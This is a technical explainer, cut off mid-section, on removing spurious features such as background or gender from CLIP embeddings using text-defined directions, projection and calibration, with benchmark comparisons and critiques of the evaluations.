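# Removing spurious features from vision-language embeddings with text descriptions

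## How a sentence becomes a direction in a shared image-text space

Vision-language embedding models turn images and sentences into vectors in a shared embedding space, where a photograph and a sentence that describes it lie close together. The best-known is CLIP, which OpenAI published in 2021. Image search and automatic labelling can use these vectors, and some image generators take them as input. The vectors also contain information that a task should ignore, such as the lake behind a bird or a person's gender in a search for doctors. Because sentences and photographs share the space, someone who can describe the unwanted feature in words can use the description's vector to remove that feature from other vectors, without retraining the model or using labelled images. Whether this works depends on how reliably the feature a model relies on can be described in words, and on how much a correct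 description helps.

### Training on pairs, classifying by caption

CLIP consists of two encoders, one for images and one for text. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained them together on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet, in batches of 32,768 pairs. Write $x_i$ for the embedding (the output vector) of image $i$ and $y_i$ for the embedding of its caption, both of length 1. For a batch of $N$ pairs, the image-to-text half of the loss is

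$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(x_i\cdot y_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(x_i\cdot y_j/\tau)}$$

The loss falls when an image lies close to its own caption and far from the other captions in the batch. A second term compares each caption with all the images in the same way, and training minimises the average of the two. The temperature $\tau$ sets how sharply the loss separates a matching pair from a similar but mismatched one. Closeness means cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. For vectors of length 1, it equals the dot product.

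This loss does not separate a bird from its background. If the caption reads "ducks on a pond", an image encoder that represents both the ducks and the pond will match the caption better than one that represents only the ducks.

A zero-shot classifier embeds a prompt for each class, such as "a photo of a landbird", and assigns each photograph to the class whose prompt embedding has the highest cosine similarity with the photograph's embedding. It is a linear classifier whose weights come from the text encoder, so it needs no training on the task. On ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition, Radford's team reached 76.2% accuracy this way, matching an older network trained on 1.28 million labelled images. Putting the class name into the template "A photo of a {label}." added 1.3 points over the bare name, and averaging 80 templates added another 3.5. An embedding therefore depends on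 phrasing as well as on the thing the phrase names, including when a single prompt is used to represent an unwanted feature.

### When the background decides

In a dataset for classifying birds as waterbirds or landbirds, the waterbirds mostly appear in front of water. The background is a spurious attribute because it correlates with the class but does not define it; a duck in a car park is still a waterbird. If a model relies on the background for its predictions, the background is also a shortcut for that model. Someone who knows only the dataset can identify the spurious attribute, but can't be sure whether a given model uses it as a shortcut.

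Some evidence suggests that CLIP's geometry encourages classifiers to rely on the background. Chuang, Jampani and colleagues (2023), in *Debiasing Vision-Language Models via Biased Prompts*, compared class prompts with background prompts. One class prompt had a cosine similarity of 0.75 with the land prompt and 0.66 with the water prompt, while the other had similarities of 0.65 and 0.70. They interpreted these differences as a sign that the classifier uses the background, though they inferred this from text alone. Mertia, Bhutra and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models*, compared pairs of vehicle photographs from UrbanCars, a benchmark with deliberately added shortcuts. Two images of the same class on the same background had a mean similarity of 0.630. A different background lowered it to 0.589 and a different class lowered it to 0.584, so the background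 affected the similarity about as much as the class did.

### From prompts to a direction

A text-defined direction is a vector built from the embeddings of prompts that describe an attribute. The simplest choice is the embedding of a single prompt, such as "a photo with a water background", but this vector contains much more than water. *Mind the Gap* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports an average cosine similarity of 0.51 between 5,000 captions embedded with CLIP's text encoder, so captions on quite different subjects still share a large common component. Deleting the direction of one prompt also deletes part of that component.

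Subtracting one prompt from another cancels what they share. Adila, Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Zero-Shot Robustification of Zero-Shot Models*, build their directions this way. If $g$ is the text encoder and $s_1$ and $s_2$ are "water background" and "land background", the direction is

$$v=\frac{g(s_1)-g(s_2)}{\lVert g(s_1)-g(s_2)\rVert}$$

The result is an axis with water at one end and land at the other.

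Attributes that have more than two values, or that need several phrasings to describe, can be represented by the span of several embeddings or differences between embeddings, which is the set of all their weighted sums. Orthogonal projection, a linear operation, then deletes the part of a vector that lies in this span. Using a larger span removes more of the attribute, but also more of the other information in the vector.

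A toy space with three dimensions shows the effect on a prediction. Let the first coordinate stand for the type of bird (positive for waterbird, negative for landbird), the second for the background (positive for water, negative for land), and the third for everything that all photographs and captions have in common. Suppose the class prompts have these embeddings:

- waterbird: (0.48, 0.36, 0.80)
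- landbird: (−0.48, −0.36, 0.80)

Both prompt embeddings have length 1, and both include some background along with the bird. A photograph of a landbird in front of water might have the embedding (−0.36, 0.80, 0.48). Its similarity to the waterbird prompt is −0.173 + 0.288 + 0.384 = 0.499, and to the landbird prompt 0.173 − 0.288 + 0.384 = 0.269, so the classifier predicts "waterbird". The bird coordinate favors the correct label, but the background coordinate has a larger effect in the opposite direction. Setting the photograph's background coordinate to zero changes the scores to 0.211 and 0.557, and the prediction becomes "landbird".

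That repair used the exact background axis, which prompts will rarely match. If captions that mention water also tend to mention ducks, the difference between the two background prompts will tilt towards the bird axis, perhaps to (0.6, 0.8, 0), about 37 degrees from the background axis. The table gives the waterbird score minus the landbird score for all four combinations of bird and background, so a positive number means the answer is "waterbird".

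| Photograph | No edit | Exact background axis removed | Tilted direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 0.92 | 0.35 | −0.06 (wrong) |
| Waterbird on land | −0.23 (wrong) | 0.35 | 0.26 |
| Landbird on water | 0.23 (wrong) | −0.35 | −0.26 |
| Landbird on land | −0.92 | −0.35 | 0.06 (wrong) |

Removing the tilted direction fixes the two failing groups but causes failures in the other two. With these numbers, the method tolerates a tilt of up to about 24 degrees. Real embedding spaces have hundreds of dimensions and no such clearly separated axes, but removing an imprecise direction can still remove some of the class information along with the spurious feature.

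### From word lists to sentences

Researchers were removing directions from embeddings before CLIP. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) used word2vec, a set of 300-dimensional word vectors learned from Google News text. They took ten pairs of words, including she and he, daughter and son, and Mary and John, and subtracted one vector in each pair from the other. They then ran a principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. One component explained most of the variance in the ten differences, and they used it as the gender direction. They had to pool the pairs because the individual differences are not parallel. "Man" is also a verb and an exclamation, "grandfather" is also a verb, and each pair has its own associations.

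The next step, called neutralising, subtracts the component along the gender direction from a word's vector and rescales the result to length 1. This should apply to "nurse" but not to "queen", so the procedure needs a list of words to neutralise (or to leave unchanged) as well as the list of pairs. An optional further step takes sets such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" and makes every neutral word equally far from both members.

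That work uses words to define the direction and then edits the embeddings of words. An image-only encoder can't take text as input, so to find its water direction, someone would have to collect photographs and label their backgrounds. In a shared embedding space, a sentence replaces the labelled photographs. It can describe anything a caption can, though someone still has to decide what it should say.

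### What the borrowed direction takes for granted

The method needs the attribute to be roughly linear in the space, meaning that changing the background from land to water should move an embedding by about the same vector whatever bird is in front of it. Adila and colleagues assume a strong version of this in their theory, treating every embedding as a weighted sum $\sum_i \gamma_i z_i$, where the concept vectors $z_i$ have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another, and the weights $\gamma_i$ are not negative. If that held exactly, deleting one concept would leave the others unchanged. Their own bird example relaxes the assumption by treating water and land as opposite ends of one axis, which requires a negative weight. Bolukbasi and colleagues used ten gender word pairs, and even for an attribute with many ready-made pairs, a single direction was an approximation.

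The method also needs the text direction to match the direction along which images differ. This is harder to take for granted, because CLIP does not mix the two kinds of embedding. Image embeddings occupy one region of the space and text embeddings another, an offset known as the modality gap. Liang and colleagues define it as the difference between the two centres,

$$\Delta_{\text{gap}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}x_i-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}y_i$$

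and measured a length of 0.82 for CLIP on 5,000 image-caption pairs. They trace it to two causes. A network with random weights already squeezes its outputs into a narrow cone, and two encoders start in two different cones. The contrastive loss then keeps them apart. At CLIP's learned temperature of 1/100, shifting the embeddings towards each other raised the loss, and a model that they trained from a starting gap of 0.04 ended with one of 0.75.

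Others dispute this explanation. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) attributes the gap to contrastive training itself, because the gap remained at the end of a simulation that excluded the other suspected causes. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) lists more possible causes, including too little training and information bias in the training data. It also notes that two earlier studies found that narrowing the gap in an already trained model may degrade performance. The gap itself is not in dispute, and *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026) still describes it as pronounced in CLIP-type models.

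If the gap between text and image embeddings were only a constant offset, it would not affect the difference between two prompts, because every text embedding would contain the same extra vector and subtraction would cancel it. A single prompt embedding would keep the offset, which is one more reason to prefer differences. But training may also have rotated or stretched one region relative to the other, and subtraction would not correct that. The figure of 0.82 measures only the distance between the two centres, so it does not show whether water minus land in text is parallel to water minus land in photographs. Checking this directly would require photographs with background labels, which text prompts are meant to make unnecessary.

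Liang and colleagues also widened the gap between image and text embeddings from 0.82 to 0.97 and had CLIP label photographs of faces, with words for animals and criminals among the possible labels. The share of offensive labels fell for every racial group (from 15.7% to 13.7% for white faces), even though the shift did not target any attribute. A better bias score after an edit is therefore weak evidence that the edit removed the feature it was meant to remove.

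### Benchmarks and measures

Much of the evidence comes from a few datasets. In Waterbirds, the task is to classify birds as waterbirds or landbirds, and the spurious attribute is the background, which is either water or land. CelebA contains photographs of celebrities. The task is to classify their hair as blond or dark, and the spurious attribute is gender. Both datasets have four groups, one for each combination of class and spurious attribute. FairFace contains photographs of faces labeled by gender, race and age, and serves mainly to test image search. Its evaluation set has 10,954 images.

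For classification the main measure is worst-group accuracy. With $f$ for the classifier, $y$ for the true class and $\mathcal{G}$ for the set of groups,

$$\text{WG}=\min_{g\in\mathcal{G}}\Pr\big(f(x)=y \mid x\in g\big),\qquad \text{Gap}=\text{Avg}-\text{WG}$$

where Avg is accuracy over all test images. A small gap is no achievement in itself, since a classifier can close it by getting worse on the easy groups. Avg also depends on how many images each group contributes, so the same classifier can earn different averages on different test sets.

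For image search, Chuang and colleagues send neutral queries of the form "a photo of a [concept] person", with concepts such as "smart", and look at who turns up in the first $k$ results. If $r_{a,k}$ is the share of those results that carry attribute value $a$, and $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of possible values, then

$$\text{MaxSkew@}k=\max_{a\in\mathcal{A}}\log\frac{r_{a,k}}{1/|\mathcal{A}|}$$

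A MaxSkew of zero means that every group has an equal share of the results. If 600 of the first 1,000 faces are men, MaxSkew@1000 for gender is log(0.6/0.5), or 0.18 with the natural logarithm. Before any edit, the large CLIP model ViT-L/14 averaged 0.206 for gender and 0.768 for race over ten queries. The formula counts only the most over-represented group, so a search that returned nobody from one of FairFace's seven racial categories and equal numbers from the other six would score log(7/6), about 0.15, which is lower than the score for 600 men.

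Scores from different papers do not line up, even for a model that nobody has edited. These are zero-shot results on Waterbirds for three versions of what is nominally the same baseline, in per cent:

| Source | CLIP model | Worst group | Average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chuang and colleagues | ViT-L/14 | 45.3 | 84.4 | 39.1 |
| Adila and colleagues | ViT-L/14 | 27.3 | 88.7 | 61.4 |
| Mertia and colleagues | ViT-L/14, 336 pixels | 39.6 | 86.2 | 46.6 |

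Part of the spread comes from differences in the models and test images. Radford and colleagues trained the 336-pixel variant for one additional epoch at higher resolution, and Adila and colleagues tested on all the images in the dataset. Different class prompts may explain more of the spread, given how much wording alone changed CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet.

The differences are as large as many of the reported improvements. RoboShot, the method of Adila and colleagues, raises their worst-group accuracy by almost 18 points, from 27.3% to 45.2%, which is still slightly below what Chuang and colleagues report for the unedited model. When Mertia and colleagues ran RoboShot in their own set-up, worst-group accuracy rose only from 39.6% to 41.9%. Gains on Waterbirds are comparable only within one paper, where the methods share a model, a baseline and test images.

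## Projection and calibration with biased prompts

Chuang and colleagues change only the text embeddings in a CLIP classifier. They multiply the embedding of each class prompt by a matrix built from sentences about the unwanted attribute, and use the results as the new classifier weights. An orthogonal projection removes the span of those sentences' embeddings, much as Bolukbasi and colleagues removed a gender direction from word vectors. A calibration step then uses pairs of sentences that differ only in the attribute. Most of the improvement comes from combining projection and calibration.

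### Comparing prompts with prompts

Before removing anything, they measure how similar each class prompt is to prompts describing the spurious attribute. On CelebA, the dark-hair prompt has a cosine similarity of 0.83 with a male prompt and 0.78 with a female one, while the blond-hair prompt has similarities of 0.77 and 0.85. In the Waterbirds similarities given earlier, the landbird prompt is likewise closer to land and the waterbird prompt is closer to water.

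A single number can summarise each set of four. Write $\beta_0$ and $\beta_1$ for the two class prompts and $a_0$ and $a_1$ for the two attribute prompts, all of length 1. Then

$$(\beta_1-\beta_0)\cdot(a_1-a_0)$$

comes to 0.13 on CelebA and 0.14 on Waterbirds. A classifier with two classes decides by the sign of $(\beta_1-\beta_0)\cdot x$, where $x$ is the photograph's embedding. If changing the background from land to water moved $x$ by $a_1-a_0$, the balance would shift by 0.14 towards "waterbird". This is why similarity between prompts suggests that the classifier relies on the background.

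The shift of 0.14 is calculated without any photographs, so it doesn't prove that image embeddings move the same way when the background changes. They may move in a different direction, or less far. The shift also has no baseline, and it matters only if it is large compared with the shift that a different bird would cause. Some of the similarity may come from wording alone, because "waterbird" and "water background" both contain "water". The measure is also a poor predictor of accuracy gaps. Its values for CelebA and Waterbirds are almost the same, yet with ResNet-50, a smaller version of CLIP, the gap between average and worst-group accuracy is 37.7 points on Waterbirds and 6.4 on CelebA. With ViT-L/14, the gaps are 39.1 and 14.9.

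Changing the photographs gives better evidence. In *Refining Skewed Perceptions in Vision-Language Models through Visual Representations*, Dai and Joshi (2024) used the masks supplied with Waterbirds to erase the backgrounds, then reran the zero-shot classifier. In all three CLIP architectures they tried, accuracy rose for landbirds on water and waterbirds on land, and fell for waterbirds on water. So the classifier was using the background, as the prompt similarities had suggested.

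They also compared prompts with photographs that did not show the named object. "A photo of a camel" strongly matched deserts without camels, and "a photo of a cow" strongly matched pastures without cows. For "a photo of a dog", they found no comparable difference between forests and deserts. Class prompts therefore carry context that is not in their wording, though how much depends on the class.

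### Deleting the span of the attribute prompts

Let $A$ be a matrix whose $m$ columns are the embeddings of the attribute prompts, with no column a weighted sum of the others. The projection matrix is

$$P_0=I-A(A^\top A)^{-1}A^\top$$

The second term picks out the part of a vector that lies in the span of the columns, and $P_0$ subtracts it. $P_0$ therefore maps every attribute prompt to zero and leaves any vector perpendicular to all of them unchanged.

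The edited classifier scores a photograph $x$ by its dot product with $P_0z$, where $z$ is the embedding of a class prompt. Because $P_0$ is symmetric and projecting twice is the same as projecting once,

$$(P_0z)\cdot x = z\cdot(P_0x) = (P_0z)\cdot(P_0x)$$

Editing only the prompts therefore gives the same dot products as editing only the photographs or editing both. In the toy space from the previous section, deleting the background coordinate from the two class prompts gives the landbird on water the same scores, 0.211 and 0.557, as deleting it from the photograph. Editing the prompts also takes less computation, since a task has a handful of class prompts but may have millions of photographs.

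The equality no longer holds once the edited vectors are rescaled to length 1, as cosine similarity requires. Rescaling a photograph's vector divides all its class scores by the same number, so the predicted class stays the same. But rescaling the class prompts can change the prediction, because the scores are divided by different numbers if the projection has shortened one prompt more than the other. In image search, the lengths of the photographs' vectors affect the ranking, but the length of the query's vector does not.

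The columns of $A$ are whole prompts, where Adila and colleagues use differences between prompts. For Waterbirds, Chuang and colleagues use eight:

- "This is a land background" and "This is a water background"
- "This is a picture of" a forest, a mountain, a wood, an ocean, a beach or a port

For CelebA they use six prompts, such as "A photo of a man" and "A photo of a female celebrity". Projecting out whole prompts removes more than gender. The blond-hair prompt has a similarity of 0.85 with the female prompt, so projecting out the female prompt alone removes $0.85^2$, or 72%, of the blond-hair prompt's squared length. Much of this is the component that all captions share, which cancels anyway when the classifier compares two classes (before any rescaling). But the projection also removes information about hair that lies in the span of the prompts.

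### Calibrating on counterfactual pairs

A few prompts rarely pin down an attribute exactly, and Chuang and colleagues give this as the reason for a second step. It uses counterfactual prompt pairs, such as "A photo of a male celebrity with blond hair" and "A photo of a female celebrity with blond hair". If a matrix $P$ has removed gender and nothing else, the two should end up in the same place. Calibration looks for a matrix that stays close to $P_0$ and brings the members of each pair together:

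$$\min_P\;\lVert P-P_0\rVert^2+\frac{\lambda}{|S|}\sum_{(i,j)\in S}\lVert Pz_i-Pz_j\rVert^2$$

Here $S$ is the set of pairs, $z_i$ and $z_j$ are the embeddings of one pair, and the norm of a matrix is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the pairs count relative to staying near $P_0$.

To solve it, write $\lambda'=\lambda/|S|$ and $M=\sum(z_i-z_j)(z_i-z_j)^\top$. Setting the derivative with respect to $P$ to zero gives

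$$2(P-P_0)+2\lambda'PM=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad P(I+\lambda'M)=P_0$$

The eigenvalues of $I+\lambda'M$ are all at least 1, so it has an inverse, and because the loss is convex the solution is the minimum:

$$P^*=P_0\Big(I+\lambda'\sum_{(i,j)\in S}(z_i-z_j)(z_i-z_j)^\top\Big)^{-1}$$

There is no training loop. The user embeds the sentences, inverts one matrix and multiplies.

The singular value decomposition shows what the inverse does. Put the differences $z_i-z_j$ side by side as the columns of a matrix $Z$ and write $Z=U\Sigma V^\top$. The columns of $U$ are perpendicular directions, and the singular value $\sigma$ of each measures how much the pairs differ along it. Then $M=U\Sigma^2U^\top$, and the inverse becomes

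$$C=U(I+\lambda'\Sigma^2)^{-1}U^\top$$

The calibration matrix $C$ multiplies the component along each direction by $1/(1+\lambda'\sigma^2)$, where $\sigma$ is the direction's singular value. With $\lambda'=1000$ and a single pair whose difference has length 0.5, the factor along that difference is $1/(1+1000\times0.25)$, or 1/251. A component keeps 91% of its length when $\sigma=0.01$, and half when $\sigma=1/\sqrt{\lambda'}$, about 0.03. Components along directions in which the pairs never differ don't change, because $\sigma$ is zero.

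Calibration is thus a second, softer projection. It shrinks the directions of differences between sentences, whereas $P_0$ removes the directions of whole sentences. As $\lambda$ grows, calibration approaches removing the span of those differences entirely. Its effect depends on the pairs the user writes. For CelebA, two pairs were enough, one for each hair colour. For Waterbirds, Chuang and colleagues list five endings for each bird ("with land background", "with water background", "in the ocean", "in the water", "in the forest") and use all ten pairs of the resulting sentences. Four of those ten compare two watery settings or two on land, so the loss also pulls together "in the ocean" and "in the water". Projection and calibration together remove or shrink up to sixteen directions for Waterbirds, eight from the attribute prompts and at most eight from the pairs.

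### The same matrix from an equalisation loss

The calibration matrix also solves a problem about one prompt at a time. In an example from Chuang and colleagues, the prompt "a photo of a doctor" should have the same similarity to its male and female versions. Starting from the prompt's original embedding $z_0$, the problem is to find a nearby vector for which this holds:

$$\min_z\;\lVert z-z_0\rVert^2+\lambda'\sum_{(i,j)\in S}(z\cdot z_i-z\cdot z_j)^2$$

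Setting the derivative to zero as before gives $z^*=Cz_0$. Applying the projection afterwards gives $P_0z^*=P_0Cz_0=P^*z_0$, which is exactly what the calibrated projection produces.

Bolukbasi and colleagues had a similar aim in their optional step for sets such as "grandmother" and "grandfather", but they moved the members of the set. Chuang and colleagues keep the pair fixed and move the target prompt, which suits a classifier because the target prompts are its weights. For image generation, where the aim is to balance an attribute rather than delete it, they use $C$ without $P_0$.

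The two losses lead to the same vector, but the similarities are equal for $z^*$, and applying $P_0$ afterward can make them unequal. In the toy space, if one counterfactual pair differs by exactly (0, 0.5, 0), calibration shrinks the background coordinate to 1/251 of its value. The waterbird prompt (0.48, 0.36, 0.80) becomes (0.48, 0.001, 0.80), and its dot product with the pair's difference falls from 0.18 to 0.0007. A classifier built from these vectors gets all four combinations of bird and background right. A projection that deletes the tilted direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) then changes the prompt to (0.31, −0.23, 0.80) and the dot product to −0.115. The classifier relies on the background again, now in the opposite direction, and misclassifies waterbirds on water and landbirds on land.

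So calibration cannot repair a $P_0$ that removes the wrong directions. The problem disappears if the differences between the pairs lie inside the span of the attribute prompts, because $P_0$ then deletes those differences too. How closely real prompts meet this condition has to be tested, and it may vary by attribute.

### Classification results

The table shows zero-shot results from Chuang and colleagues, with worst-group accuracy followed by average accuracy, both as percentages. They set $\lambda$ to 1000 throughout.

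| Benchmark and model | Unedited | Projection only | Projection and calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, ResNet-50 | 39.6 / 77.3 | 48.1 / 83.6 | 74.0 / 78.7 |
| CelebA, ResNet-50 | 75.9 / 82.3 | 61.4 / 86.4 | 82.2 / 84.4 |
| Waterbirds, ViT-L/14 | 45.3 / 84.4 | 61.4 / 86.4 (doubtful) | 68.8 / 84.5 |
| CelebA, ViT-L/14 | 72.8 / 87.6 | 71.1 / 87.0 | 76.1 / 86.2 |

Projection alone is unreliable. With ResNet-50, it raises worst-group accuracy by 8.5 points on Waterbirds but lowers it by 14.5 points on CelebA, even though CelebA's spurious attribute, gender, is the easier of the two to describe in words. Average accuracy on CelebA rises by 4.1 points, so projection would look like an improvement to someone who checked only the average.

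Calibration raises worst-group accuracy above the unedited model's in all four rows, by 3.3 to 34.4 points. On Waterbirds with ResNet-50, it lowers average accuracy by almost five points compared with projection alone, though the average stays slightly above the unedited model's. The gains are smaller with the larger model, ViT-L/14, which has lower worst-group accuracy than ResNet-50 after calibration on both benchmarks.

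One of the projection results is probably wrong. In the revised version of May 2023, the results for CelebA with ResNet-50 and Waterbirds with ViT-L/14 are the same in every column: 61.4 for the worst group, 86.4 on average and a gap of 25.0. Different models on different datasets are very unlikely to match so exactly. A second table, on the contribution of each step, repeats the numbers for CelebA with ResNet-50, so the Waterbirds entry is more likely to be the copying error, though the second table may have taken its figures from the first. The effect of projection alone on Waterbirds with ViT-L/14 is best treated as unknown.

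Chuang and colleagues also compare their method with classifiers trained on labelled images, using figures from Zhang and Ré. The strongest of these classifiers is Zhang and Ré's contrastive adapter, a small network trained on top of CLIP's embeddings to bring images of the same class together. Chuang and colleagues describe their own gaps between average and worst-group accuracy as comparable or even smaller. Their gap is smaller than the adapter's in one case out of four, Waterbirds with ResNet-50, where it is 4.7 points against 5.7. But their method is also less accurate there, scoring 74.0% on the worst group against the adapter's 83.7%, and 78.7% on average against 89.4%. With ViT-L/14 on Waterbirds, the adapter leads by 18 points on the worst group.

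The text-only method does better against other baselines. A plain linear classifier trained on the Waterbirds images with ResNet-50 reaches 93.5% on average but 7.9% on its worst group, because using the background helps it classify the training images. Deep feature reweighting, which retrains a model's last layer on balanced groups, also scores below calibration on Waterbirds, with at most 65.9% for ViT-L/14. However, it used group labels predicted by the zero-shot classifier in that comparison. With true group labels, Dai and Joshi got 85.67% from it with a ViT version of CLIP.

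### Which parts matter

Varying $\lambda$ makes little difference. With ResNet-50 on Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rises from 71.8% at $\lambda=200$ to 72.9%, 73.5% and 74.0% at 400, 600 and 1000, while average accuracy falls from 80.8% to 78.7%. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rises from 80.7% to 82.2%. This is unsurprising given the formula, since for a single pair with a difference of length 0.5, $\lambda=200$ already shrinks the component along that direction to 1/51 of its original size, leaving little for a larger $\lambda$ to remove.

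Leaving out one of the two steps matters much more. These are worst-group accuracies with ResNet-50:

| Edit | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.6 | 75.9 |
| Projection only | 48.1 | 61.4 |
| Calibration only | 55.6 | 81.6 |
| Both | 74.0 | 82.2 |
| Both, pairs without class names | 57.5 | 52.8 |

On CelebA, calibration alone produces nearly all the improvement, as in the toy space. On Waterbirds, neither step helps much without the other. Chuang and colleagues' explanation is that prompts can describe gender fairly easily, whereas backgrounds need the projection as a starting point. The results are consistent with this. "Male" and "female" cover the attribute as CelebA labels it, but a photograph can show land or water in many ways, and the eight attribute prompts add beaches, ports and mountains that the pairs leave out.

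The last row of the table replaces pairs such as "a male celebrity with blond hair" and "a female celebrity with blond hair" with pairs that mention only the attribute. Worst-group accuracy falls by 16.5 points on Waterbirds and by 29.4 on CelebA, where it ends up 23 points below the unedited model. One plausible reason is that the difference between a male and a female prompt includes whatever captions usually associate with each gender, including hair, and stating the same hair colour in both prompts would cancel some of that. On CelebA, naming the attribute correctly helped only when the prompts also held the class fixed, so each task needs its own pairs.

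### Image search

For search, Chuang and colleagues edit the embedding of the query. They take ten descriptions of a person (good, evil, smart, dumb, attractive, unattractive, lawful, criminal, friendly and unfriendly) and measure MaxSkew over the first 1,000 FairFace results, where zero means equal shares. The averages over the ten queries are:

| Model and attribute | Unedited | Projection only | Projection and calibration |
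|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32, gender | 0.206 | 0.146 | 0.102 |
| ViT-B/32, race | 0.743 | 0.755 | 0.638 |
| ViT-B/32, age | 0.797 | 0.635 | 0.641 |
| ViT-L/14, gender | 0.206 | 0.349 | 0.200 |
| ViT-L/14, race | 0.768 | 0.605 | 0.461 |
| ViT-L/14, age | 0.703 | 0.706 | 0.662 |

Calibration lowers the skew in every row, but for gender with ViT-L/14 it drops only from 0.206 to 0.200. For a single query, those scores would correspond to 614 and 611 people of the more common gender among the first 1,000. Projection alone raises the skew to 0.349, or about 709 people. With the smaller ViT-B/32, the same prompts halve the gender skew, so the benefit of naming gender depends on the model as well as the words.

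The score for race changes most in ViT-L/14. A score of 0.768 means that about 31% of the results come from one of the seven racial categories, and a score of 0.461 means that about 23% do. An equal share would be 14%.

These figures measure only the mix of faces retrieved. The test doesn't measure relevance, because a query like "a photo of a smart person" has no correct answers, so an edit that made the query vaguer could improve the score by returning a broader mix of faces. The classification results are stronger evidence because an edit that destroys useful information also lowers classification accuracy.

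### What a meaningless prompt can do

Dai and Joshi tested the projection formula with different sources for the direction, including photographs. They applied it to image embeddings and removed one vector at a time, choosing a sentence or a picture that matched the photograph's own background. These are worst-group accuracies on Waterbirds for zero-shot classification:

| Vector removed from each photograph | ViT | ResNet |
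|---|---|---|
| None | 35.67 | 36.14 |
| "A photo of land" or "a photo of waterbody" | 17.45 | 26.64 |
| A finer description: ocean, lake, forest or bamboo forest | 46.57 | 44.24 |
| A random scene photograph | 42.68 | 48.29 |
| A random photograph of the same finer category | 57.94 | 71.34 |
| The exact background | 55.45 | 75.23 |

A correct but general description did serious harm, while a more specific one helped. "Waterbody" may be so close to "waterbird" that removing it also removes evidence about the bird, though the experiment doesn't isolate the cause. A photograph from the right category worked better than either description. With the ResNet model, even a randomly chosen scene did slightly better than the best text. These tests used a single prompt and no calibration, so they test how well text describes a background, not the full method of Chuang and colleagues.

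Dai and Joshi's CelebA experiment included a control that the original work lacks, which was to remove the embedding of a meaningless string of letters and digits. They trained a linear classifier for blond hair on the image embeddings, then removed a text vector from each one. With the ViT model and no removal, the worst group scored 47.22%. Removing "a photo of a male celebrity" from men and "a photo of a female celebrity" from women raised this to 68.33%. Removing the meaningless string raised it to 61.67%, about two thirds of the improvement from the real prompts. With the ResNet model, the meaningless string gave almost nine tenths of the improvement, 11.67 points out of 13.33.

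Most of the benefit in this experiment therefore had nothing to do with gender. It probably arose because any text embedding contains the component common to all captions. Removing that component from every photograph's embedding could shift all the classifier's scores, and a shift towards "blond" would help blond men, the rare group that such a classifier tends to miss. The average fell by about a point with the meaningless string, as it would if the decision threshold had moved.

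That result doesn't carry over directly to class prompts edited by $P^*$, where the component common to both classes cancels before any rescaling. But a rise in worst-group accuracy after removing a named direction is not enough to show that the gain came from removing the named attribute. Chuang and colleagues come closest to a control with the prompt pairs that omit the class, which show that the wording matters a great deal. They report no run with attribute prompts that describe something irrelevant.

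### What "no data" leaves to the user

Chuang and colleagues say that their method needs no input data, class labels or group labels. This is correct in a narrow sense, since the formula for $P^*$ contains only text embeddings, and *Debiasing Vison-Language Models with Text-Only Training* (2024) also groups both versions of the method with the image-free ones. But the user still has to supply the information that labels would have provided. They must know that the background is the spurious attribute, know which values it takes, and write sentences that combine those values with every class.

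The attribute prompts for Waterbirds are oracle prompts, written by someone who already knew the benchmark's spurious attributes. According to Dai and Joshi, the backgrounds come from four categories: ocean, lake, forest and bamboo forest. The eight attribute prompts explicitly mention ocean and forest. Accuracies obtained with these prompts therefore show how well the method works after the hard part of the diagnosis, identifying the spurious attributes, is done. In *PRISM* (2025), a language model does this step by generating scene descriptions from the class prompts. Even a correct list may be incomplete, and Gerych, Parent and colleagues (2026) warn in *WRING Out The Bias* that projecting out one bias can amplify others that nobody considered.

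Labels can also enter through the choice of settings. *FairerCLIP* (Dehdashtian, Wang and Boddeti, 2024) uses sensitive attributes for validation but not for training, and cites Chuang and colleagues among the precedents. This conflicts with the claim that Chuang and colleagues' method uses no group labels at all. The conflict hardly matters for $\lambda$, because any value between 200 and 1000 gives nearly the same result. It matters far more for the choice of sentences, because Chuang and colleagues write that they "found" two pairs sufficient for CelebA, and testing this requires photographs with known hair colour and gender.

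A user with no labelled images can't run that check. Someone with hair-colour labels but no gender labels would be worse off. On CelebA, they would see the ResNet-50 projection raise accuracy from 82.3% to 86.4%, but they couldn't see that worst-group accuracy had fallen by 14.5 points.

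## Learned prompt tokens trained against a bias predictor

*A Prompt Array Keeps the Bias Away* (Berg, Hall and colleagues, 2022) uses labelled images instead of a text description to specify the unwanted attribute. Photographs of faces, labelled by gender, determine what is removed during training, which produces two vectors that go in front of every search query.

### Two losses that pull against each other

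CLIP's text encoder turns a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), each represented by a vector, into one embedding. Berg and colleagues add two vectors to the front of this sequence that don't correspond to any word, and train only those two by gradient descent. The text and image encoders stay frozen, so a search engine can compute its image embeddings once and reuse them.

Write $p$ for the added tokens, $g$ for the text encoder, $x_i$ for the embedding of face $i$ and $a_i$ for its labelled gender. Each query $t_k$, such as "A photo of a smart person", gives the face a score:

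$$s_k(x_i)=x_i\cdot g([p,t_k])$$

The queries don't mention gender, so ideally the scores would carry no information about it. An adversary, here a small neural network, tries to predict the gender from the list of scores $s(x_i)$. If $h_a$ is the probability it gives to gender $a$, its loss over $N$ faces is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log h_{a_i}\big(s(x_i)\big)$$

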